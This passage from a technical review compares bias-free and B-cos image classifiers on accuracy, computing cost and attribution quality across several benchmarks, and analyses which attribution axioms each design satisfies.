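Six networks lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points, two lost 2.6, and three lost about 5 or more. Training difficulties are a more likely cause of the largest losses than limits on expressive power. Those limits apply equally to every network in the table, yet DenseNet-161 lost 5.7 points and the deeper DenseNet-201 only 1.6. The bias-free ResNet-101 also scored below the bias-free ResNet-34, which has a third of the layers. Removing the biases could make training harder because it also changes the normalisation layers that keep deep networks trainable. The table has one result per network, so chance may also have contributed. A better training recipe, if one is found, might recover some of the loss.

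For shallower networks, Hesse and colleagues suggest that the layers learn some kind of averaging that compensates for the missing biases. They did not test this idea, but it is mathematically possible. A unit without a bias can't compare a feature with a fixed threshold, but it can compare it with the average strength of many other features. That average scales with the input, so the network stays homogeneous. In natural photographs the average also varies much less than any single feature, so it can largely replace a fixed threshold, though probably less well when the input has only a few features to average.

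It is therefore reasonable to expect an older convolutional network to lose around one point of accuracy on photographs, but this does not hold for every network or kind of data. Hesse and colleagues advise users to check first whether their model can do without biases.

A network described as "bias-free" isn't necessarily homogeneous. Zarka and colleagues built an image classifier with no learned biases that matched ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but its activation subtracts a fixed threshold from the size of each value. That constant makes the network non-homogeneous, so its accuracy isn't evidence about X-DNNs.

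Their smaller experiments, with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, are more relevant here. The error was 28.1 percent with the absolute value, a homogeneous activation, and 26.5 percent with a ReLU with a fixed threshold. A linear classifier on the raw pixels had an error of 60.5 percent. Most of the hidden layer's benefit therefore didn't require a threshold, despite the proof that networks without one can fail badly on some problems.

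### Accuracy of B-cos networks

Under a standard 90-epoch training schedule, the B-cos networks in the table scored 0.2 points (ResNet-50) to 2.0 points (ResNeXt-50) lower than their standard counterparts. Böhle and colleagues reported similar losses in 2022 for the first B-cos networks, which had no normalisation layers. DenseNet-121 lost 1.1 points, ResNet-34 lost 1.6 and an Inception network lost 1.9. Training the B-cos DenseNet for 200 epochs with a better schedule closed its gap, but the standard network did not get the same extra training.

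Some of these results depend on the choice of baseline. In 2022, the B-cos VGG-11 was more accurate than the standard version, at 69.6 percent against 69.0, but in the later paper it was less accurate, at 69.0 percent against 70.4. The standard network's accuracy changed more than the B-cos network's, and the later comparison probably used a standard VGG-11 with batch normalisation.

B-cos networks compare much better with standard networks trained without biases. The differences range from −0.6 to +6.2 points, and Böhle and colleagues conclude that the gap to the baselines vanishes. This suggests that the cosine factor does little harm and that most of the accuracy loss comes from giving up biases.

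A user who doesn't need exact attributions would choose the standard network with its biases, so comparing B-cos with that network measures the accuracy lost. Comparing B-cos with a bias-free network makes it look best where the bias-free network is weakest. The B-cos ResNet-101 leads the bias-free version by 6.2 points because the bias-free version is unusually poor. The B-cos version is still 1.1 points behind the standard network. B-cos networks are also less strictly bias-free than their lack of bias parameters suggests, because their six-value input contains a constant.

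The gap widened when Böhle and colleagues trained four networks more intensively, for 600 epochs with a recipe designed for ConvNeXt, the modern convolutional design that Markou adapted for denoising.

| 600 epochs | B-cos accuracy | Difference from standard |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | −1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.2% | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% | −5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 79.7% | −4.4 |

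The B-cos ResNet-50 gained 3.6 points from the longer training, but the standard one gained more, and the gap between them grew from 0.2 to 1.4 points. Böhle and colleagues note that other researchers had carefully tuned the recipe for the standard ConvNeXt, and they expect similar tuning to improve the B-cos version. That is plausible, but it also means that the gaps under 90-epoch training may be small partly because the standard networks had not reached their full accuracy.

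For vision transformers, the loss in accuracy depended mainly on model size. Böhle and colleagues trained both versions of each model with the same 90-epoch schedule, testing plain transformers and transformers that first pass the image through four convolutional layers.

| Top-1 accuracy | Standard | B-cos | Difference | Difference with convolutional first layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | −10.3 | −5.3 |
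| Small | 74.4% | 69.2% | −5.2 | −1.2 |
| Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Large | 75.8% | 75.1% | −0.7 | −0.1 |

The B-cos Base model is only as accurate as the standard Small one. The gap narrows at larger sizes partly because the standard models almost stop improving, with only half a point between Base and Large. That plateau probably comes from the short training. The 2024 benchmark by Hesse and colleagues lists 81.43 percent for a publicly available Base model, about 6 points above the standard Base model here and 7 above the B-cos version. These results therefore don't show that a large transformer trained to its full accuracy would lose almost no accuracy with B-cos layers.

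Independent measurements in the benchmark also show a small loss for ResNet-50, with 75.88 percent accuracy for the B-cos version and 76.12 percent for the standard one. Hesse and colleagues also tested accuracy on damaged images by dividing each photograph into patches and deleting whichever one lowered accuracy most. The standard ResNet-50 then classified 41.9 percent of the images correctly, the bias-free version without normalisation 39.5 percent and the B-cos version 34.1 percent. After further training on images with missing patches, the standard network reached 54.0 percent and the B-cos network 38.3 percent, a gap of almost 16 points despite their nearly equal accuracy on intact photographs.

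All these figures come from image classifiers published between 2021 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about larger models with more training. The best B-cos network among them reached 80.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet. For some designs, converting a trained network loses less accuracy than training from random weights.

### Computation

Removing biases makes a network slightly cheaper to run, but B-cos layers add work. With B = 2, the output of a unit is

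ŵᵀx × |ŵᵀx| / ‖x‖

Besides the usual multiplication ŵᵀx, the layer has to rescale its weights to length 1, compute the length of the input under the filter at every image position, and multiply the linear output by the resulting factor. In the 2022 paper, Böhle and colleagues found that these extra steps increased training and inference time by up to 60 percent compared with standard models of the same size. They expected an optimised implementation to reduce this overhead considerably. Networks that keep their weights at their original lengths, as the converted ones do, avoid the rescaling.

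A B-cos network takes extra time on every prediction but saves time only when someone asks for an explanation. Suppose a forward pass and a backward pass to the input each take one unit of time on a standard network. IG with 128 steps, the number Hesse and colleagues used, then takes 256 units. A B-cos explanation takes two passes at 1.6 units each, or 3.2 units. Each explanation saves about 253 units, and each prediction takes 0.6 units longer. The B-cos network therefore saves time overall if users explain more than about one prediction in 420, or about one in 60 if 20 steps of IG are enough. It saves no time for users who would be satisfied with Gradient × Input on a standard network.

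When attributions are part of training, every step has to compute them, so the savings in computation are much larger. Hesse and colleagues compared Gradient × Input on an X-DNN with Expected Gradients, a variant of IG that samples its baselines from the data. In the survival experiment, they used an attribution prior that favors reliance on few features and trained on 200 random samples of 100 people each. The X-DNN gave the best predictions among the methods that need one gradient per example. Expected Gradients needed about 32 sampled baselines to match it.

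They then measured the time and memory needed for that setting on a ResNet-50, using batches of two ImageNet images. A training step took 1.12 seconds with Expected Gradients and 0.0086 seconds with the X-DNN, so Expected Gradients took about 130 times as long. It also used 14.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 4.2 for the X-DNN. Computing 32 gradients instead of one would explain only a 32-fold difference in time. The rest presumably comes from other overheads in that implementation, and the ratio could be lower with different software or larger batches.

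Expected Gradients with more than 32 baselines predicted survival slightly better than the X-DNN. Hesse and colleagues attribute the difference to the X-DNN's lack of biases and its fixed baseline of zeros, and think the faster training often justifies the slightly worse predictions.

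## How well the attributions do in tests

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a photograph, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They hide the pixels with the highest scores, use the scores in training, check whether the scores fall on the right object, or delete part of a picture and compare the change in the network's output with that part's score. These tests measure different things, and a method can do well in one and badly in another.

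### Masking pixels in order of their scores

Hesse and colleagues tested X-Gradient on AlexNet with four masking metrics. To mask a pixel, they replaced it with the matching pixel from a heavily blurred copy of the image.

- Keep Positive Mask hides everything with a negative score, then hides the positive features from the lowest score to the highest. It records the area under the curve of the target class's logit. With good scores the logit stays high for a long time, so higher is better.
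- Keep Negative Mask does the same for negative features, so lower is better.
- Keep Absolute Mask ignores signs, keeps the largest scores longest and records accuracy. Higher is better.
- Remove Absolute Mask hides the largest scores first, so accuracy should fall quickly. Lower is better.

| | Keep Positive | Keep Negative | Keep Absolute | Remove Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlexNet, IG with 128 steps | 7.57 | 1.67 | 25.22 | 11.12 |
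| Ordinary AlexNet, random scores | 3.68 | 3.68 | 14.12 | 14.10 |
| Bias-free AlexNet, IG with 128 steps | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Bias-free AlexNet, X-Gradient | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Bias-free AlexNet, plain gradient | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Bias-free AlexNet, random scores | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

On the bias-free network, X-Gradient does as well with one gradient as IG does with 128. This follows from the theory, because the two methods give the same map there, and any metric that depends only on the map and the network must score them equally. The difference of 0.04 on Keep Absolute Mask presumably comes from estimating IG's integral numerically. The tests also show that this map clearly beats random scores on all four metrics, which the theory does not imply. The plain gradient, without the multiplication by the input, is hardly better than random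 on Keep Positive Mask and worse than random on Keep Negative Mask, but it has the network's best score on Remove Absolute Mask.

Removing biases reduces the compute that attributions need, but nothing in the table suggests that it makes them better. IG scores 7.57 on the ordinary AlexNet and 7.38 on the bias-free one, a gap that means little by itself because the two networks' logits may differ in scale. But the ordinary network also leads on the two metrics that use accuracy, even after each network's random score is subtracted. On Keep Absolute Mask, for example, IG beats random scores by 11.1 points on the ordinary network and by 8.3 on the bias-free one.

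The table also lacks a row for Gradient × Input on the ordinary AlexNet, the obvious alternative for someone who can compute only one gradient and doesn't want to retrain. Partly blurred photographs are unlike anything in the training data, so when accuracy falls, these metrics can't distinguish the effect of missing information from the effect of an unfamiliar kind of image.

### Training with attribution priors

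Attribution priors provide a more practical test. The network trains on the objective

prediction loss + λ × Ω(attributions)

where Ω is a penalty on unwanted attributions and λ sets its strength. If the attributions misdescribe the network, the penalty acts on the wrong features, so better attributions should lead to better-trained networks.

In the survival experiment, which used the US health survey NHANES, the prior favors uneven attributions. It adds up the differences between all pairs of features' average attributions, then divides the sum by the total of those average attributions. Three features with average attributions of 1, 1 and 1 score 0, while 3, 0 and 0 get the highest possible score. Relying on few features helps a network trained on data from only 100 people.

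For each sample, Expected Gradients picks a random baseline from the data and a random point on the line from there to the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between input and baseline. A single sample can be far off. For the one-ReLU network from the first section, with the baseline fixed at 0 and an input of 2, the correct score is 1. Each sample instead gives 2 if the random point lands where the function is rising, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise, so only the average is correct.

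Expected Gradients needed about 32 samples to match X-Gradient in this experiment. Hesse and colleagues tuned λ separately for each method, but for larger numbers of samples they kept the λ that had worked best with one sample. Expected Gradients might have matched X-Gradient with fewer samples if they had tuned λ for each number of samples.

The experiment measures predictions for new patients, so it gives only indirect evidence about attributions. A penalty can improve predictions by making a network simpler, even if the attribution scores it uses are wrong. Hesse and colleagues also did not report whether a prior improved the ResNet-50 on which they measured the 130-fold difference in training time.

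### Guiding image models towards the object

In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) used attributions to train models on everyday photographs, each of which can contain several kinds of object. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, using bounding boxes (rectangles that people draw around objects) to indicate where the evidence for a class should lie. Their "energy" score is the share of a class's positive attribution that falls inside its boxes, and they added the negative of this share to the loss. To save time, they explained only one randomly chosen class per image at each training step.

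IG on an ordinary network would have been too slow for this, so they used a bias-free ResNet-50, where it takes one pass. For the B-cos ResNet-50 they had to write a version of the contribution map that training can differentiate. These are the results when they applied the loss to attributions at the input:

| | Attribution inside the boxes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, Gradient × Input | 55.8% | 69.0% |
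| Bias-free ResNet-50, IG in one pass | 62.3% | 68.9% |
| B-cos ResNet-50, contribution map | 71.7% | 79.4% |

To reach their best energy scores, the ordinary and bias-free networks lost much more classification performance than the B-cos network did. With milder guidance, some bias-free networks improved by 7.2 points in energy and 1.4 in F1, but better localisation generally came with lower F1.

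The method needs little annotation. With boxes for only 25 images, energy rose by up to 23 points while F1 fell by 0.3. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50 percent during training made almost no difference, because the loss doesn't require the attribution to fill the box. Results with an alternative loss that does require this got worse as the boxes grew.

The loss optimises energy, so a higher value mainly shows that training can move the attributions. It doesn't prove that the network has stopped using the background. Energy counts only positive attributions, so a network could still use the background as evidence against a class.

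A test on Waterbirds-100 avoids this problem by measuring accuracy. The dataset's training pictures show every landbird on land and every waterbird on water, but its test pictures mix the backgrounds. Rao and colleagues guided B-cos networks with bounding boxes for 1 percent of the training images. Averaged over four runs, accuracy on the hardest group, waterbirds pictured on land, rose from 43.4 to 56.1 percent, and overall accuracy rose from 68.7 to 71.2 percent. The guided networks evidently relied less on the background, but their accuracy on the hardest group was only about 6 percentage points above the 50 percent expected from random guessing between two classes.

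Applying the loss at the last convolutional layer improved localisation for all three kinds of network, including the ordinary one with biases, so these experiments don't show that guidance needs exact attributions.

### The grid pointing game

The localisation scores in earlier sections come from the grid pointing game. For this test, Böhle and colleagues built 500 grids, each 3 × 3, on which an evenly spread map scores 11 percent. They compared the contribution map of a B-cos network, IG on the same network, and IG on the standard version of that design.

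| | Contribution map | IG on the B-cos network | IG on the standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 85.6% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 93.4% | 46.3% | 24.9% |
| ResNet-50, 600 epochs | 86.2% | 45.2% | 27.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 600 epochs | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |

The 32.7-point gap between the two maps for the B-cos ResNet-50 comes from the credit that IG gives pixels for their effect on the shrinking factors. A missing bias term can't explain the gap, because IG from an all-zero baseline (the default in the software library that Böhle and colleagues used) also sums exactly to this network's logit.

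The B-cos and the standard ResNet-50 differ in their units, biases and training loss, any of which could contribute to the gap between them. The loss may matter more than it seems to, because the softmax loss of standard classifiers doesn't change when all logits rise by the same amount. A dog in one corner can therefore raise the logit for "teapot" along with all the others, which the grid score counts as an error. The B-cos loss discourages raising all the logits together in this way.

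The 600-epoch recipe, which made the B-cos ResNet-50 more accurate, lowered its localisation score by 4 points.

Böhle and colleagues tested vision transformers on an easier version of the grid test. A transformer's attention spans the whole image, so a grid is a much more unusual input for it than for a convolutional network. They therefore moved the transformer across the grid in overlapping windows. This takes more computation, so they used 2 × 2 grids, on which a uniform map scores 25 percent. The B-cos Base model scored 74.6 percent with its contribution map and 55.2 percent with IG, and IG on the standard model scored 42.1 percent. Adding four convolutional layers in front of the B-cos transformer raised the contribution map's score to 86.5 percent.

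### Faithfulness or a preference for objects

An object detector could score 100 percent on the grid test without access to the network being explained, so a high score does not prove that an attribution map describes the network's computation.

A correct map can also get a low score. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) shows a grid with dogs of two breeds in opposite corners. The network classifies each dog correctly when given each picture separately. In the grid, features of one dog also raise the logit of the other's breed, because the network pools evidence from the whole picture. A faithful map has to show this, which lowers its score on the grid test.

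Their alternative, DiFull, removes the ambiguity by passing each picture in a 2 × 2 grid through the convolutional layers separately and giving it its own classifier. The other three pictures can't affect that classifier's logit, so any attribution to them is definitely wrong. Two opposite corners show the same class, which exposes methods that highlight everything typical of a class, whether or not the network used it.

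Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, makes this mistake. It computes one weight for each channel and applies it at every position, so the map highlights a butterfly in a disconnected corner as well as the one connected to the classifier.

Contribution maps and Gradient × Input can't fail this way, because a disconnected pixel's weight and gradient are exactly zero. DiFull can therefore be used to detect a faulty method, but it can't show which of two exact decompositions of the same logit is better.

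For B-cos networks, the grid test is most useful as a description of the network and its map together. The map's contributions add up to the logit, so a score of 90.2 percent means that most of the positive terms in the map's sum come from the right picture. This helps someone reading the map, but IG spreads the same logit much more widely over the grid.

### Smoothing and the choice of images

In the grid test, Böhle and colleagues blur every map except Grad-CAM's over 15 × 15 pixels before scoring it. This affects the result because the score counts only positive values, and blurring first lets neighbouring positive and negative values cancel. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the right picture have values of 3 and 1, and two in a wrong picture have 5 and −4. Without blurring, the right picture gets 4 of the 9 positive points, or 44 percent. Averaging each pair gives 2 and 2 in the right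 picture and 0.5 and 0.5 in the wrong one, which raises the right picture's share to 80 percent.

Blurring makes sense because adjacent pixels with values of 5 and −4 together contribute only 1 to the logit. But the result depends on the width of the blur. Rao and colleagues found that smoothing improved IG greatly on some architectures and much less on others. The B-cos comparison used the same width for IG and for the contribution maps, which is fair, but a wider blur could change the gap between them.

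Localisation improved further when Böhle and colleagues kept only the strongest 11,300 or so of the 451,584 pixels in a grid. Much of the attribution outside the correct picture therefore consists of weak values that a viewer would hardly notice.

The choice of images also matters. Böhle and colleagues fill the grids with the pictures that each network classifies correctly and most confidently, and Rao and colleagues require a confidence of at least 0.99. Without this rule, a picture might contain little evidence for its own class, and a faithful map would have nothing clear to highlight. But the rule limits the scores to easy pictures and leaves out uncertain or wrong predictions, where attributions are often most needed. Because each network's confidence determines its own grids, two networks may also be tested on different pictures.

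### Deleting parts of synthetic birds

Deletion tests remove parts of an image and measure how the network's output changes, so they don't rely on the assumption that the evidence lies on the object. But removing parts of an image may also change the output for reasons unrelated to the missing content.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided this by generating their own images. Their dataset has 50,000 training and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Each species is a combination of a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail, and the software can render any bird without any of these parts. The training set includes incomplete birds, so test images with missing parts resemble the training data. A part's score is the sum of the attribution values within it.

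The benchmark has three main measures. Completeness, unlike the axiom of the same name, measures whether the parts marked as important are enough to preserve the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the attribution leaves out irrelevant parts. Correctness compares the ranking of the bird's five parts by attribution with their ranking by how much the logit drops when each is removed. A value of 0.5 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Contrastivity uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird, and measures whether each species' map favours the parts that belong to it.

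| | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Gradient × Input | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, IG | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Bias-free ResNet-50, X-Gradient | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, contribution map | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Hesse and colleagues report that removing the biases from ResNet-50 slightly improves completeness and correctness but reduces contrastivity, compared with IG on the ordinary network. The 0.01 gain in correctness is too small to mean anything, since two training runs of the ordinary network differed by 0.022. The gain in completeness comes entirely from the component that tests whether attributions leave out irrelevant parts, which rose from 0.81 to 0.93. The bias-free network did slightly worse on the other three components. The 0.11 loss in contrastivity is larger than any difference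 they saw between two runs of the same model.

The first row of the table is the fairer comparison for anyone who can compute only one gradient. Compared with Gradient × Input on the ordinary ResNet-50, the bias-free network's attributions are better on all three measures, and far better on completeness. The theory predicts this benefit, because one gradient now gives the IG scores. The bias-free network's architecture also differs in other small ways, so removing the biases may not account for all of the difference.

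The B-cos network ranks the parts better than the ordinary or bias-free ResNet-50. Its correctness of 0.69 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.38, against 0.18 for IG on the ordinary network. It is also the network most sensitive to the background. Removing a background object lowered its logit by at least 5 percent in 13 percent of cases, but almost never did so for the other networks.

Cartoon birds on simple backgrounds are much easier to classify than photographs, and the classifiers reach 96 to 100 percent accuracy on them. An attribution method that fails on them has a serious problem, but success doesn't guarantee that it will work on real images.

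### Deleting patches of photographs

The 2024 benchmark by Hesse and colleagues uses the in-domain single-deletion score for photographs. It divides each ImageNet picture into 16 squares, blanks them one at a time, and measures each square's importance by how much the correct class's logit drops. The attributions within each square are then summed. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the logit drops, averaged over the validation set. A score of 1 means both rank the squares in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

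Before the test, every network trains for 30 more epochs on ImageNet, with one randomly placed square blanked in half of the pictures, so that it is used to blanked regions. Because the placement is random, it carries no information about the class.

| | Network trained on deleted squares | Network without that training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Gradient × Input | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| ResNet-50, IG from zero | 0.196 | 0.208 |
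| ResNet-50, IG from random noise | 0.255 | 0.261 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, contribution map | 0.314 | |
| BagNet-33 | 0.797 | |

The extra training on images with blank squares changes the ranking. Grad-CAM is clearly the best method on ResNet-50 before this training, but falls behind IG with a random-noise baseline afterward. Grad-CAM has an even larger lead in the older protocol, which deletes more and more pixels from a single picture, scoring 0.537 against 0.162 for IG with a zero baseline. Which method appears more faithful therefore depends heavily on how the test deletes pixels.

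On the ordinary ResNet-50, even the best of the methods that work on any network scores low and explains little about which squares matter. The B-cos map does better, at 0.314, but the improvement is much smaller than in the grid test. The table has no entry for IG on the B-cos network, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement comes from the network and how much from the map.

Replacing IG's scores with their absolute values lowers the result from 0.196 to 0.111, so the signs are useful. Many earlier studies found that absolute values improved results, but they used protocols that delete most of the picture.

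Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect of biases by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with one without batch normalisation, and with one that had the remaining biases removed as well. Removing batch normalisation improved the scores of every attribution method they examined, and removing the remaining biases improved almost all of them further. The pattern was similar for VGG-16. This is the best evidence on photographs that removing biases helps attributions in general, not only Gradient × Input. Batch normalisation may lower the scores partly because it adds constants of its own, though Hesse and colleagues think the normalisation itself could also be harmful.

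Part of the effect could come from less accurate networks being easier to explain. Across the benchmark, these networks tended to have higher scores, and each removal lowered accuracy, from 76.9 percent for the standard network to 75.1 and then 73.3 percent after the extra training.

An exact attribution can score low here without being wrong. If a network's logit depends on both an eye and a beak, deleting either one can remove the whole logit. Similarly, setting either feature to zero in min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) lowers the output by 1, although IG gives x₂ no credit. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one square at a time treats the squares as if the network processed them independently, and regard this as a necessary simplification.

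### Why BagNets score so high

BagNets come close to satisfying that simplification by design. A BagNet-33 computes class scores separately for each window of 33 × 33 pixels, then averages them over all the windows. The attribution assigns each window's score to that window's location. This is exact at the level of windows, even if the network has biases, because each window's score already includes them.

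Blanking a region then lowers the logit by that region's contribution minus what a blank region would contribute. Suppose four separate regions contribute 5, 2, 1 and 0 to a logit of 8, and a blank region would contribute 0.5. Blanking them one at a time lowers the logit by 4.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. These drops have the same order as the attributions, so the rank correlation is 1. No region's contribution depends on what the others contain, so distant regions can't interact as the eye and the beak do.

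In real BagNets, the windows overlap. The test squares are 56 pixels wide, so many windows near a square's edge also include pixels from the neighbouring square. Deleting one square therefore changes the scores of windows centred in its neighbours, which probably explains part of the difference between 0.797 and 1.

BagNets thus score high both because their attributions describe how they reach their decisions and because they are the kind of network that the test assumes. Hesse and colleagues similarly suggested that BagNet leads on FunnyBirds because it processes pixels more independently than the other networks and so loses less when a map assigns one number to each place.

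The independence also limits what the network can recognise. A BagNet-33 can detect a wheel or a patch of fur, but not whether two wheels are the right distance apart if they don't fit in one window. Its ImageNet accuracy was 64.2 percent before the extra training and 68.4 percent after it, compared with 75.8 percent for the B-cos ResNet-50.

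## What exactness guarantees and what it does not

In both X-DNNs and B-cos networks, attributions sum exactly to a logit. This property is only one of the six axioms from the first section, and the two designs differ on the others.

### The axioms one by one

X-Gradient scores equal the Integrated Gradients (IG) scores from a zero baseline, so they satisfy all six axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues set out. Hesse and colleagues compared X-Gradient with other methods that need one gradient, none of which satisfies all six. Expected Gradients with a single random sample satisfies only sensitivity (b).

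The guarantee covers only the zero baseline, which weakens sensitivity (a) considerably. IG can start from any baseline, including a copy of the input with one feature set to zero. By completeness, that feature's IG score then equals the effect of removing it. With an all-zero baseline, sensitivity (a) applies only to inputs with a single nonzero feature, and photographs have many. A feature can therefore score zero without violating the axiom even if removing it would change the output, as x₂ does in min(x₁, x₂) when 0 < x₁ < x₂.

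B-cos contribution maps satisfy fewer of the axioms:

| Axiom | X-Gradient on an X-DNN | B-cos contribution map |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes, if no layer adds a constant |
| Sensitivity (a), zero baseline | Yes | Yes, if no layer adds a constant |
| Sensitivity (b) | Yes | No |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | No |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes, if the combined network runs both networks and adds their weighted outputs |
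| Symmetry preservation | Yes | No |

All three failures occur because these axioms concern the function from inputs to outputs, while the contribution map also depends on how the network computes that function.

A small network violates two of them at once. Take three B-cos units with B = 3, whose weights point along (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and add their outputs with weights 2/3, √2/3 and √2/3. A unit with B = 3 returns (ŵᵀx)³/‖x‖², so the total is

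[(2/3)x₁³ + (1/6)(x₁ + x₂)³ + (1/6)(x₁ − x₂)³] / ‖x‖²

Expanding the cubes turns the numerator into x₁³ + x₁x₂², which is x₁‖x‖². The network therefore returns exactly x₁ for every nonzero input, just as a single linear unit with weights (1, 0) does. At the input (3, 4), the attributions are:

| | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear unit, contribution map | 3 | 0 | 3 |
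| Three B-cos units, contribution map | 1.72 | 1.28 | 3 |
| Three B-cos units, Gradient × Input | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The two networks compute the same function but have different contribution maps, which violates implementation invariance. The second map also violates sensitivity (b), because it gives x₂ more than 40 percent of the credit although the output doesn't depend on x₂.

Symmetry fails in a similar way. Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂, using the three B-cos units for x₁ and a linear unit for x₂. Swapping the features doesn't change the output, yet at (3, 3) the contribution map assigns 2 to x₁ and 4 to x₂.

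Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which states that only path methods always satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. A path method adds up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input. The function x₁ has gradient (1, 0) everywhere, so every route from zero to (3, 4) gives the scores (3, 0), as does any average over routes. A method that gives different scores here must therefore violate at least one of the four properties.

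Sundararajan and colleagues also give a practical reason to want implementation invariance. A network with more parameters than it needs can compute the same function with different parameter values, and its random initialization may determine which values training reaches. They consider it undesirable for attributions to depend on this. The three-unit network shows that the B-cos design allows this problem, but because the example is artificial, it doesn't show how often trained B-cos networks have it.

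### A claimed proof for B-cos maps

Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *SIC*. SIC extracts features with a B-cos network and classifies an image by how similar its features are to those of a few training images from each class. The paper presents proofs that B-cos explanations, and therefore SIC's, satisfy all six axioms. The proofs treat W(x) as fixed, on the grounds that it doesn't change while someone explains a single input.

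Fixing W(x) turns the network into a linear model, for which all six axioms hold. But sensitivity (b), implementation invariance and symmetry are conditions on the network's outputs at all inputs, and W(x) changes with the input.

The proof of implementation invariance has a gap. It assumes that W₁(x)x = W₂(x)x for every x and concludes that W₁(x) = W₂(x). This follows if both rows are constant, but when they vary with x, each input gives only one equation for a whole row. At (3, 4), for example, the linear unit has the row (1, 0) and the three-unit network has (0.573, 0.32), yet both output 3. The proofs for sensitivity (b) and symmetry have the same gap.

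Wolf and colleagues use a stronger version of sensitivity (a), in which a feature should have a nonzero score if changing it alone changes the prediction. The single B-cos unit from earlier, with weights (1, 0) and B = 2, does not meet this requirement. Changing its input from (3, 4) to (3, 0) raises the output from 1.8 to 3, but x₂ has a score of zero at both inputs.

The arguments for completeness and linearity hold, except that SIC adds a fixed bias to every logit, so its contributions sum to the logit minus that bias. The errors in the other proofs don't affect SIC's test results. On FunnyBirds, a benchmark of synthetic bird images, SIC scored 0.97 for completeness, 0.72 for correctness and 0.95 for contrastivity, slightly above the B-cos ResNet-50 on all three.

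### What a score of zero means

Both designs multiply each feature by a weight, so a feature of zero always gets a score of zero, and a feature near zero usually gets a score near zero. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this can make attributions misleading. The affected parts of an image depend on how the input represents colours.

Image classifiers usually receive normalised pixels, with the dataset's average subtracted from each colour channel. For ImageNet, these averages are usually 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel with zero in all three channels is therefore brownish grey. After division by the standard deviation, a black pixel has a red value of about −2.1 and a white one about 2.2, so black and white are almost equally far from this grey baseline. If an animal has roughly the average colour, X-Gradient will give its body little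 attribution, even if the network is very sensitive to those pixels.

Changing the input encoding can change the attributions. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical outputs for handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes the same values minus 1. Gradient × Input and integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline produced different maps for the two networks. IG with a black image as its baseline produced the same map for both, because the baseline shifted with the pixel values.

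The second network needs a bias to give the same outputs as the first. For a single weight w, the first network computes wx, and the second has to compute w(x − 1) + w, where the added w is the bias. A bias-free network can't add this term, so an engineer who chooses the input encoding of an X-DNN also chooses its baseline. Changing the encoding later requires retraining, and the new network will generally compute a different function.

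An engineer can still compute IG on an X-DNN from a nonzero baseline, such as a black image when zero represents grey. But the gradient is constant only along lines from the origin, so this again requires computing many gradients.

B-cos contribution maps don't refer to a baseline, but they are also computed by multiplying inputs by weights, so an input of zero gets zero contribution. The six-value encoding solves this problem for black pixels because no colour is encoded as six zeros.

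### A logit is not a probability

The scores in both designs divide up a logit, while users usually see a probability. The same contribution can change the probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting logit. With a sigmoid, raising the logit from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50 to 88 percent, but raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent.

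A more serious problem arises in networks with a softmax, because adding the same amount to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can be any function g(x) of the input. Adding g changes the gradient of every logit by the gradient of g, but not the predictions, the training loss or the gradient of the loss. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

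Removing biases doesn't help. Suppose a network computes the logits 2x₁ for "cat" and x₂ for "dog", and a second network adds 5x₂ to both. Neither has biases. At the input (1, 1), they compare as follows:

| | Cat logit | Dog logit | Probability of cat | Scores for the cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 2 | 1 | 73% | (2, 0) |
| Second network | 7 | 6 | 73% | (2, 5) |

Each attribution is exact and satisfies all six axioms for its own logit. In the second network, x₂ appears to be the main evidence for "cat", although raising x₂ lowers the probability of "cat" in both networks.

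Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this problem because g cancels. The "cat" scores minus the "dog" scores are (2, −1) in both networks. The difference between two homogeneous functions of the same degree is also homogeneous, so these scores are exact too.

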